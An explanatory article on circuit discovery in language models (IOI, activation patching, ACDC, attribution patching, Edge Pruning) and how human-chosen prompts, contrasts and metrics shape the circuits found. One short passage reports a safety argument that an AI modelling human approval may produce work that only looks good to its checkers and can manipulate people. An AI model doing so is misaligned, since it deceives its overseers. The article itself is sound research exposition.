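# How circuit discovery in language models depends on prompts and contrasts chosen by people

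## What is a circuit, and what does a person choose before the search for one begins?

Circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding the small part of a neural network that produces a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine a trained network's weights and internal values to work out which algorithms it runs. Most of the work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. A study might report that 26 components of a model together complete a certain kind of sentence.

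The components that researchers report as a circuit depend partly on choices they make before the search begins. They decide which behaviour to explain, which prompts represent it, what to compare those prompts with, and how to score the result. The search then identifies the parts of the network that account for that comparison under that score.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running total at each token position. The total starts as the original token's numbers, and each layer adds its output to it.

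Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the stream. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, so a head at the last word of a sentence can retrieve information from a name near the beginning. The heads within a layer work independently of each other. MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then computes next-token probabilities from the logits. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each layer.

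The input to a component is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can treat each term as a separate connection in a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and a connection runs from each node to every node downstream of it. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of these nodes and connections, that links the input text to the output scores. Researchers hypothesise that it produces the behaviour in question, which they then need to test.

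### Indirect object identification

The recurring example in this literature comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An English speaker expects "Mary" next, and the model predicts it too. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Every name was a single token, so one prediction is enough to check the model's answer.

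The measure of the behaviour was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A gap of 3.56 makes the first token about 35 times as probable as the second. Even so, the right name received a probability of only 49% on average, with the rest going to other tokens.

The logit difference measures only how much higher the model scores one name than the other, which is largely why researchers like it. If a component raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally because a name should come next, the difference doesn't change and the component is left out of the explanation. Studying how the model predicts that a name comes next would therefore require a different metric. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference partly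 because it leaves out such components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that using probability as the metric can miss components that work against the right answer.

A clean prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour. It is paired with a corrupted prompt, an altered version in which the behaviour is absent or different. For IOI, the standard corrupted prompt keeps the template but uses three unrelated names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so no name is the right answer. The two prompts share their grammar, the store, the gift and the expectation of a name, but differ in who the people are and whether one of them appears twice. The circuit has to explain only this difference, which is called the contrast.

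Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline, some heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier token. Other heads pass that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group of heads attend less to "John". These heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. The circuit also contains heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over the copying if an experimenter disables the usual ones.

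They wrote that they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and has an interpretable algorithm. Later researchers had a further reason: others had already studied it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included IOI in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, because of its long record. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used it again in a public competition between circuit-finding methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists the task's attractions: a one-token answer that is easy to score, a template that varies in controlled ways, and an existing literature to compare with. These are good reasons to run an experiment on IOI, but they give no reason to think IOI is special among the things GPT-2 small does.

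### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters to a behaviour through ablation, which means replacing the component's output and measuring how the metric changes. They have to choose what to replace it with. Setting the output to zero can cause problems because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They used the average output across a set of prompts instead, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever stays the same.

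The choice of prompts to average over matters a good deal. An average over the IOI prompts would have kept the information that one name is repeated, because this is true of every IOI prompt, and the model needs that information to solve the task. So they averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template separately, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

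A component can also receive the value it had on one particular corrupted prompt. This is activation patching, and for IOI it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with its saved value.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed clean run.

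If the chosen head normally copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, its saved value doesn't favour "Mary", and the logit difference falls. If the head deals with grammar, its output hardly differs between the two prompts, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the model could not write a sentence without it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark and recall its city, while using values from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the components that register the language.

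The experimenter can also copy values in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. This tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, whereas the first procedure tests whether the component is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two procedures as symmetric. If the answer requires two components at once, patching corrupted values into either one breaks the behaviour, so the first procedure finds both, but restoring only one of them does not bring the behaviour back.

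### Faithfulness

Patching single components yields candidates. To test a whole circuit, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. Hanna and colleagues define the operation exactly. Take a component v, which receives connections from earlier components u. Its input during the test is

input to v = Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ], summed over all u,

where z(u) is the output of u in the current run, z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 if the connection from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every i at 1, this is an ordinary run on the clean prompt. With every i at 0, it amounts to a run on the corrupted prompt.

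Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives this treatment:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here, the metric m is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on clean prompts. G is the whole graph, so m(G) is the result with nothing ablated. C is the circuit, and m(C) is the result with everything outside the circuit ablated. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty circuit, so m(∅) is the result with every component ablated. The denominator is therefore the amount of behaviour to explain, and the numerator is the amount the circuit restores. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the metric, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the score can fall outside this range. It is above 1 if the circuit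 outperforms the full model and below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of the formula, without the baseline. Their circuit reached a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. The full formula gives the same figure if the fully ablated model has no preference between the names, so that m(∅) is 0. If a different corrupted prompt made the ablated model favour "John", with m(∅) at −3, the same 3.10 would count as 93%. The score therefore depends directly on the choice of corrupted prompt and the choice of metric. Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted input "defines the task to a large extent" and that the metric also defines the task.

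More than one circuit can have high faithfulness. A smaller version of the IOI circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, matched the model's logit difference about as closely as the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added two tests, one for missing components and one for unnecessary ones. Their circuit failed the hardest version of the test for missing components.

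### The workflow and the choices in it

By 2023 enough studies had followed this pattern for Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, to write it down as a procedure. Researchers:

1. observe a behaviour, assemble a dataset of prompts that reproduces it, and choose a metric;
2. choose the graph, which means deciding how finely to divide the model;
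3. patch the graph's connections again and again, removing as many as they can while the behaviour persists.

One example from Conmy and colleagues is a study of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model prefers two-digit endings above 17. The study measured this preference as a difference in probability and used corrupted prompts in which the start year ends in 01, so that almost any ending would be correct. Conmy and colleagues note that in practice people repeat the three steps several times, with slightly different prompts or a finer graph, until the explanation satisfies them.

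Conmy and colleagues automated only the third step. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. They claimed only partial success even at this step. ACDC tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, and its results were very sensitive to the metric and the settings. They left systematically varying the corrupted prompts to future work. In "automated circuit discovery", then, an algorithm searches a space that a person has already defined, and the person still supplies everything in the table below.

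| Choice | What Wang and colleagues chose for IOI | A choice in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ending the sentence with the name that occurs only once | Ending a span of years with a later year |
| Prompts | 15 templates with random names, places and objects | 2,000 sentences from an existing dataset on subject–verb agreement (Hanna and colleagues) |
| Corrupted prompts | The same templates with three unrelated names | Only the second "John" changes, to a third name such as "Sally" (Hanna and colleagues) |
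| Metric | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's whole set of predictions departs from the model's (Conmy and colleagues) |
| Size of unit | One attention head at one token position | Heads and MLP blocks at all positions together, or single neurons |
| Threshold | Heads with a large effect on the logit difference | A fixed cut-off for each connection (Conmy and colleagues), or the smallest circuit that reaches a target such as 80% faithfulness (Rai and colleagues) |

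Each row involves further decisions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) counted six for ablation alone, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which value to substitute, and at which token positions. They compared seven well-known studies on these six decisions and found that no two made all the same choices.

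Benchmarks can make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and score a method on its results across all ten. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but anyone who wants to examine a single circuit must still choose a threshold.

### What it means for a task to depend on people

A task may depend on people because a person picked it, because its description uses human concepts, or because nobody could have picked it without knowing something about human beings. For some actual tasks, one of these claims is true and another is false, though the three are easy to confuse.

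People picked every task mentioned so far. Rai and colleagues define a task in circuit research as a "human-defined concept" that has no formal specification, only a dataset that represents it. But a person can pick a task whose description doesn't refer to anything human. In sequence completion, another standard task, the model sees token A followed by token B, later sees A again, and should predict B. The tokens can be random, and describing the task requires only the ideas of "same token" and "next token".

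IOI is different, since it is described in terms of names, giving and indirect objects. But describing a behaviour in human concepts does not show that its mechanism is specific to human affairs. The rule that solves IOI is to output whichever name has occurred only once, and at least part of the circuit can be described without mentioning people. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of random tokens, the two heads that detect the repeated "John" also attended to repeated tokens.

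Some tasks can be chosen without a human model, which is a system's learned representation of how people think, judge or behave. A program that listed every simple pattern of repeated tokens could arrive at sequence completion without one. But whoever thought of IOI knew that people give each other things and that a reader of English will expect "Mary". Having a language model propose new tasks instead of a person would still involve a human model, because the language model would draw on what it had learned about people from human writing.

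This dependence matters because some safety researchers want AI systems that have no model of humans, and an automated interpreter that needed one would not qualify. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for such systems. It warns that a system with a model of human approval may produce work that only looks good to the people who check it, and that an accurate model of people makes them easier to manipulate.

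## How do path patching, ACDC and edge pruning use the prompts they are given?

Circuit-finding algorithms all start from clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a metric. They differ mainly in how they decide which connections, or "edges", to keep. In path patching (2022), a researcher tests one route through the model at a time and decides what to test next. ACDC (2023) goes through the connections one by one and applies a fixed rule. Edge attribution patching (EAP, 2023) estimates the importance of every connection at once, and Edge Pruning (2024) learns which connections to keep.

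The oldest of these methods now matter mostly because later ones developed from them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes EAP-IG, a 2024 refinement of edge attribution patching (EAP), as the state of the art and uses it as the baseline for its own method. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) covers path patching alongside EAP and EAP-IG.

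### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, a head's changed output reaches every later component. If the logit difference falls, the head may have acted on the prediction directly, or it may have passed information to a later head that did. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell these cases apart. They pick a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input of some later heads or the final state of the residual stream. The sender's corrupted value then reaches the receiver only by routes that avoid other attention heads. For IOI, one test takes four runs of the model:

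1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, with its three unrelated names, and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save every output again.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender at its corrupted value and all other attention heads at their clean values. Recompute the MLP blocks and save what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

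Wang and colleagues averaged the results of patching over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Their first receiver was the final state of the residual stream. Patching three heads in the late layers lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. After studying where the first three heads attended, they concluded that these heads copy names and made them the receivers in the next round. In that round they found four earlier heads that steer the copying, and they kept working back towards the input in this way.

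Every test therefore uses the prompts and the metric, and a person reads the results between tests. Some of the decisions were loose. For example, Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily chose" to keep eight backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%. People also chose much of what the prompts contain. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects came from a hand-made list of 20 common words.

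Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the procedure into a test of explicit claims. A claim in their sense has four parts: a graph of the model, a set of paths through it that supposedly matter, a measure δ of how far two outputs differ, and a distribution D of prompt pairs. To test it, they expand the graph until each path from input to output has its own copy of the prompt. Paths on the list receive the original prompt x, and all other paths receive a second prompt x′. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. The size of the failure is

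unexplained effect = average of δ( normal output on x, patched output on x and x′ ), over all pairs in D.

The dataset D is part of the claim, so changing the prompts changes the claim. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the dataset "an essential part of the behavior" and state that path patching "makes no claims outside the tested distribution". A path may contribute nothing on the chosen prompts only because of some regularity in them, such as two effects that happen to cancel.

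A researcher can choose the second prompt to control which heads the test finds. For example, GPT-2 tends to continue "The organization estimates that 40-" with a somewhat larger number. If the second prompt always contains a different number, a head that only registers that a number is present has the same output on both prompts. The test therefore leaves it out and keeps the heads that use the number's value.

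Researchers also choose how to average the metric. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's average logit difference with the model's average. A circuit whose logit difference is 1 too high on half the prompts and 1 too low on the other half would therefore get a perfect score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer to compare outputs prompt by prompt and then average, which exposes such errors. But sometimes the cancellation is useful. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model stores facts about animals and uses prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. The model may also favour the more common word. Adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger" makes that preference cancel on average, so the components behind it drop out of the explanation. Whether those components are part of the behaviour depends on what the researcher meant to study.

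The prompts need not come from templates. In their main experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to explain two induction heads in a small two-layer model. They used 100,000 excerpts of ordinary web text as prompts, with another random excerpt as the second prompt each time. In the textbook account, an induction head relies on an earlier head that records which token came just before. This account explained only 28.2% of the two heads' effect on the model's prediction errors. The figure rose to 73.5% when they added paths that let the heads match up to three preceding tokens and copy words merely because they had already appeared. The test needed no hand-made contrast, but the researchers had chosen the two heads in advance, and they found each improvement by looking at attention patterns and at the words where the explanation failed.

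### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues replaced these round-by-round decisions with a rule. Their default metric is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model, P, and those of the reduced model, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

It is 0 when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. ACDC then runs as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
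2. At the current node, take one incoming connection and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the reduced model on the clean prompts and compute its average KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming connections, then move on to the next node, until none is left.

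Step 2 uses the corrupted prompts, step 3 uses the clean prompts and the metric, and step 4 uses τ. KL divergence needs no list of right and wrong answers, so the researcher has one less decision to make. It also makes the choice of contrast matter more, because any effect of the contrast on any token counts as part of the behaviour.

ACDC's best-known result is on the year-span task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), where it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand. That circuit has 262 connections as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them, although these covered all five types of component. This run used a threshold of 0.01585, and its metric was the difference in probability between later and earlier years, not KL divergence.

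The choice of metric affects how well ACDC recovers a circuit found by hand. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the connections in the hand-found circuit from the rest across a range of thresholds, where 1 is a perfect score. On the year-span task, it scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the difference in probability. On IOI, the scores were 0.869 and 0.589. A metric that only rewards the right answer can mislead the search, because deleting a head that works against the right answer improves the score. One early run on IOI passed through subgraphs with logit differences as low as 1.5 and as high as 5.0, on either side of the full model's value.

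The threshold τ also changes which circuit ACDC returns. On IOI, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. With τ at 0.00398, it returned 443 connections. Those connections involved heads that work against the right answer, which the stricter run had missed, and some heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC and the two older methods they tested were "very sensitive to the corrupted distribution". The clearest case comes from two small transformers whose circuits were known in advance because a tool called Tracr had compiled them from short programs. One computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. ACDC scored 0.679 on the first and 0.200 on the second when it replaced values with those from other inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly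 when it replaced them with zeros.

Replacing activations with zeros can work worse than replacing them with activations from corrupted prompts. In one task, a small model fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. With corrupted prompts, ACDC found a circuit with 98 connections and a logit difference of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the full model. With zeros and the same threshold, it kept 177 connections and the logit difference was about −2.9, so the circuit favoured a wrong name.

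In the compiled models, a contrast can also hide a component from ACDC. A transformer adds numbers to each token to encode its position in the text. Two inputs of equal length have identical position numbers, so swapping values between them doesn't change the output of a component that depends only on position. ACDC would therefore delete all its connections, even when the component is essential to reversing a list. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position numbers in the corrupted inputs so that ACDC could detect these components.

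ACDC's record is therefore mixed even on the tasks it was built for. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), Atkinson calls the results relatively poor and sees the method's lasting value in how it frames the problem, with an algorithm searching for circuits and researchers grading it against circuits they already know.

### Edge attribution patching

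ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which becomes impractical for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate that Neel Nanda had proposed. They measure how much the value on a connection differs between the two prompts, and multiply this by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a small change in that value. In the notation of the faithfulness test, for a connection from component u to component v,

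score(u→v) = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · ∇L.

Here z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and L is the metric with its sign reversed, so a higher L means worse performance. The gradient ∇L is taken at the input of v during the clean run. Both factors are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Two forward runs give the outputs, and one backward pass, which is also used to train neural networks, gives the gradients for all connections at once.

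People choose the two prompts, which determine the difference in brackets, and the metric, which determines the gradient. A connection that carries the same value on both prompts scores exactly 0, whatever else it does in the model.

Researchers compute the score for each pair of prompts, average over the dataset, and keep the connections with the largest absolute averages. This gives one ranking, and so one circuit, for the whole dataset. A connection that scores 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 1, the same as a connection that scores 1 throughout. If it scores 2 on one half and −2 on the other, it averages 0 and drops out. The procedure thus assumes that all the prompts use the same circuit, which may not be true of prompts from different templates.

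EAP needs more guidance from the researcher than ACDC in one respect, because it cannot use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean run, KL divergence compares the model's predictions with themselves, so it is at its minimum of 0. Its gradient there is also 0, and every connection would receive a score of 0. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference, for which someone must specify the right and wrong answers.

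On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were only weakly related to the effects of actually patching each connection (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement). EAP still matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They suggested running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, which improved the match on the Python task.

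But a good match to a hand-found circuit is limited evidence. The people who found the circuit chose the prompts, contrast and metric they started from, so an algorithm scores well by agreeing with their choices. Syed and colleagues add that hand-found circuits contain mistakes and that none exists for a behaviour nobody has studied yet. Hanna and colleagues showed that EAP's circuits shared most of their nodes with reference circuits but could still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

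### EAP-IG and CEAP

Hanna and colleagues traced part of this failure to the gradient. On a clean prompt, the model may give its answer such a high probability that a small change in some value makes almost no difference, even though replacing the value entirely would make one. The gradient is then close to 0, so EAP ranks the connection as unimportant.

Their remedy, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It measures the gradient at several points on a straight line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and takes the average:

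score(u→v) = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x_k), for k = 1 to m, with x_k = x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).

The method blends the vectors that represent the tokens, since there is no word halfway between "John" and "Sally". x stands for the vectors from the clean prompt and x′ for those from the corrupted prompt. Five steps were enough in practice. Blending also makes KL divergence usable again, because the model's predictions on the blended inputs differ from those on the clean prompt.

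The corrupted prompt supplies the replacement values, as in EAP, and is now also the starting point of the line, so it affects where the algorithm measures the gradients.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. For subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits had no faithfulness below 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the connection from the input to the first MLP block. On a task that asks for a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP's circuit of 2,000 connections was only about half faithful, while EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness. On IOI with the logit difference, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real activation patching exceeded 0.8.

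Hanna and colleagues had also filtered the prompts in these tests. The category task is hard for GPT-2 small, so they removed every prompt on which the model's preference for the right answers was below 0.1, which left 198. This is sensible, since a circuit can't explain a behaviour that the model doesn't show, but it means the circuit describes the model only on prompts where the model does what the researchers expected.

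Wu and colleagues identified a remaining error in EAP-IG and corrected it with a method they call conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Let a(x_k) be the value on a connection at step k of the line, this time with K steps numbered from 0, and let ∇M(x_k) be the gradient of the metric there. The two scores are then

EAP-IG: Σ ∇M(x_k) · ( a(x_K) − a(x_0) ) / K

CEAP: Σ ∇M(x_k) · ( a(x_{k+1}) − a(x_k) )

summed over k from 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives each gradient the same weight, as if the value on the connection changed by equal amounts at every step. It usually doesn't. Suppose the value goes from 0 to 9 in the first of two steps and from 9 to 10 in the second, and that the metric responds at a rate of 1 during the first step and 0 during the second. The metric has changed by 9. CEAP gives 1 × 9 + 0 × 1 = 9, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average rate of ½ by the total change of 10 and gets 5.

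Wu and colleagues proved that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as activation patching, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong. The proof covers a simplified case, since real models combine their components in more complicated ways. In practice, CEAP's main benefit is stability across samples of prompts. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each. The edge overlap between the circuits was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about equal, at similar faithfulness. They ran each template separately because they had found that different templates lead to different circuits.

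*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the estimate, which also accounts for how the gradient changes. Such corrections bring the score closer to the true effect of swapping one prompt's values for the other's, but they do not address whether that swap was the right one to study.

### Edge Pruning

Scoring connections one at a time, however accurately, ignores how they work together. Two connections may each seem dispensable because the other can take over. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore searched for the whole set at once. Their stated objective is to find the circuit C that minimises

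average of KL( full model's predictions on x ‖ circuit's predictions on x and x′ ), over all pairs (x, x′) in the task,

subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c,

where |C| and |G| are the numbers of connections in the circuit and in the full graph. The constant c is the required sparsity, meaning the share of connections that the circuit must do without.

There are too many possible sets of connections to try them all, so Edge Pruning gives each connection a mask, a number from 0 to 1 that replaces the on–off switch i of the faithfulness test. When the mask is between 0 and 1, the connection carries a blend of its current and corrupted values. Because the predictions change smoothly with the masks, gradient descent can adjust all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. At the end, the algorithm rounds each mask to 0 or 1, for instance with a cut-off of 0.5.

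Without further pressure, the masks would all stay near 1, since the full model matches itself perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the KL divergence:

penalty = λ₁ (t − s) + λ₂ (t − s)²

Here s is the current sparsity and t is a target that rises from 0 during training. While s is below t, removing connections lowers the penalty. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training, and they grow while s remains below t. A second set of masks switches off whole components, because high sparsity was hard to reach with masks on connections alone.

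The comparison below, from Bhaskar and colleagues, uses IOI prompts from 30 templates. Every circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the connections. Lower KL divergence is better.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s (over 5 hours) | Too slow to run | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
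| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

EAP is by far the fastest method on a small dataset, but also by far the least accurate. Edge Pruning hardly slows down with more prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. Their comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time, so it does not show which of these two current approaches is better. Edge Pruning's advantage was much smaller on prompts from a single IOI template. It also recovered both compiled Tracr circuits perfectly, again with zeros as the replacement values.

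Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.87 million connections, using 32 Nvidia H100 processors. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". They searched for one circuit using prompts that gave an instruction and another using prompts that gave three worked examples. The instruction circuit has 1,041 connections and the worked-example circuit has 1,464, each less than 0.04% of the model's connections. Each circuit is nearly as accurate as the full model on the type of prompt used to find it, with 79.25% against 82% on the instruction prompts and 87.25% against 89.25% on the worked-example prompts.

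The two circuits share 653 connections, which is 63% of the smaller circuit and an edge overlap of 0.35. The circuit found with worked examples dropped from 87.25% to 75.75% accuracy when the prompts used an instruction instead. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a common mechanism produces much of the behavior in both settings and that each setting needs additional components. The prompt format therefore affected which connections the search returned, even though the task has a formal definition and a single right answer. The circuits were also hard to understand because each has more than a thousand connections, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region.

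### What the researcher still supplies

*Unboxing the Black Box* credits attribution patching with reducing the need for human supervision "during the process". That is accurate for the search itself, which between 2022 and 2024 went from a researcher reading plots after each round to a computation that can finish in seconds. The preparation changed much less. Bhaskar and colleagues write that the user "curates" pairs of prompts that differ in the crucial features of the task, and their algorithm cannot determine which features are crucial. Hanna and colleagues define a task as the pairs plus the metric, so their method cannot start until somebody has supplied both.

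KL divergence is a partial exception, since researchers can use it without naming the right answers. But it has not replaced the older metrics. EAP cannot use it, and Wu and colleagues report numerical problems with it and rely on differences in probability or logits. They also point out that people still judge whether different prompts count as the same task, and call for a definition based on the model's internal workings.

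Faster search makes the researcher's choices easier to examine. Few people would repeat a five-hour search just to see what a different corrupted prompt would give, but when a search takes 21 seconds, a researcher can run it under dozens of contrasts and compare the circuits.

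## How does the circuit change when the contrast changes?

In a hypothetical model, only three components affect the completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The metric is the logit of "Mary". A format component detects the kind of sentence in which a name comes next and adds 2 to the logit. A repetition component detects that "John" has occurred twice and adds 3. A copying component copies any name it finds into the output and adds 1, which brings the total to 6.

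Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces only the second "John" with "Sally". The sentence format is the same and there are still names to copy, so patching the format component or the copying component changes nothing. Patching the repetition component lowers the metric by 3. The effects are 0, 3 and 0, and the search returns a circuit with one component. With everything ablated, the model still scores 2 + 1 = 3, because two components have the same output on both prompts. The faithfulness of the one-component circuit is therefore

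(6 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 1.

Now let the corrupted prompt be a line from a recipe, with no names and different grammar, on which all three components contribute 0. The effects are 2, 3 and 1. The same one-component circuit now scores 3, against 0 with everything ablated, and its faithfulness is

(3 − 0) / (6 − 0) = 0.5.

A researcher who wanted a faithfulness of at least 0.8 would have to add the format component, which brings the score to 5/6. Another corrupted prompt might keep the repeated name but break up the sentence, so that only the format component's contribution disappears. The search would then return only the format component, which shares no components with the circuit found by changing "John" to "Sally", even though the model is the same in every case.

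Effects in real models don't add up this neatly, since components interact and some take over when others fail. But researchers face this choice of corrupted prompt even on IOI. Mueller and colleagues made eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt for their benchmark. The table shows four of them for a prompt in which Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers a nail to somebody. The right answer is "John".

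| Names in the corrupted prompt, in order | What changes | What stays the same | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick, John, Bob | No name occurs twice | The two people in the first clause | None |
| Max, Fred, Max | Who the people are | The first person mentioned is the one who gives | Fred |
| John, Nick, Nick | The order of the names in the first clause | Who gives, and to whom | John |
| Nick, John, John | Who gives, and to whom | The order of the names in the first clause | Nick |

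With Max and Fred, a component that detects only that the first person is mentioned again gives the same output on both prompts, so the search leaves it out. The model may still need that information to find the answer. Mueller and colleagues use the version with Bob to compare circuit-finding methods. They note that using a random third name changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it over a random one.

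If the answer stays the same, as it does when only the order of Nick and John changes, there may be nothing for attribution patching to explain. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software toolkit that generates corrupted prompts automatically, though the user still has to choose the strategy. It separates strategies that change the answer, such as swapping the name or place the answer depends on, from those that preserve it, such as paraphrasing or adding a distraction. The toolkit reserves answer-preserving prompts for checking whether a finished circuit still works after superficial changes, and it logs a warning if a user tries to search for a circuit with them.

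### Start years ending in "01" and "00"

In the year-span, or greater-than, task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), the usual corrupted prompt has a start year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, examined what this contrast removes. Their method traces the connections that contribute to a prediction on a single prompt, so they could count separately how often each attention head took part on ordinary and corrupted prompts.

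When the start year ended in 01, all the heads that were important on the ordinary prompts were also important on the corrupted prompts. When it ended in 00, the heads that earlier work had identified as greater-than heads became less important. This difference arises because a war that began in 1701 cannot have ended in 1700, so the model still has to compare possible end years with the start year, even though only one of the hundred is too early. If the war began in 1700, no year in that century comes before the start, so the model has no end year to rule out.

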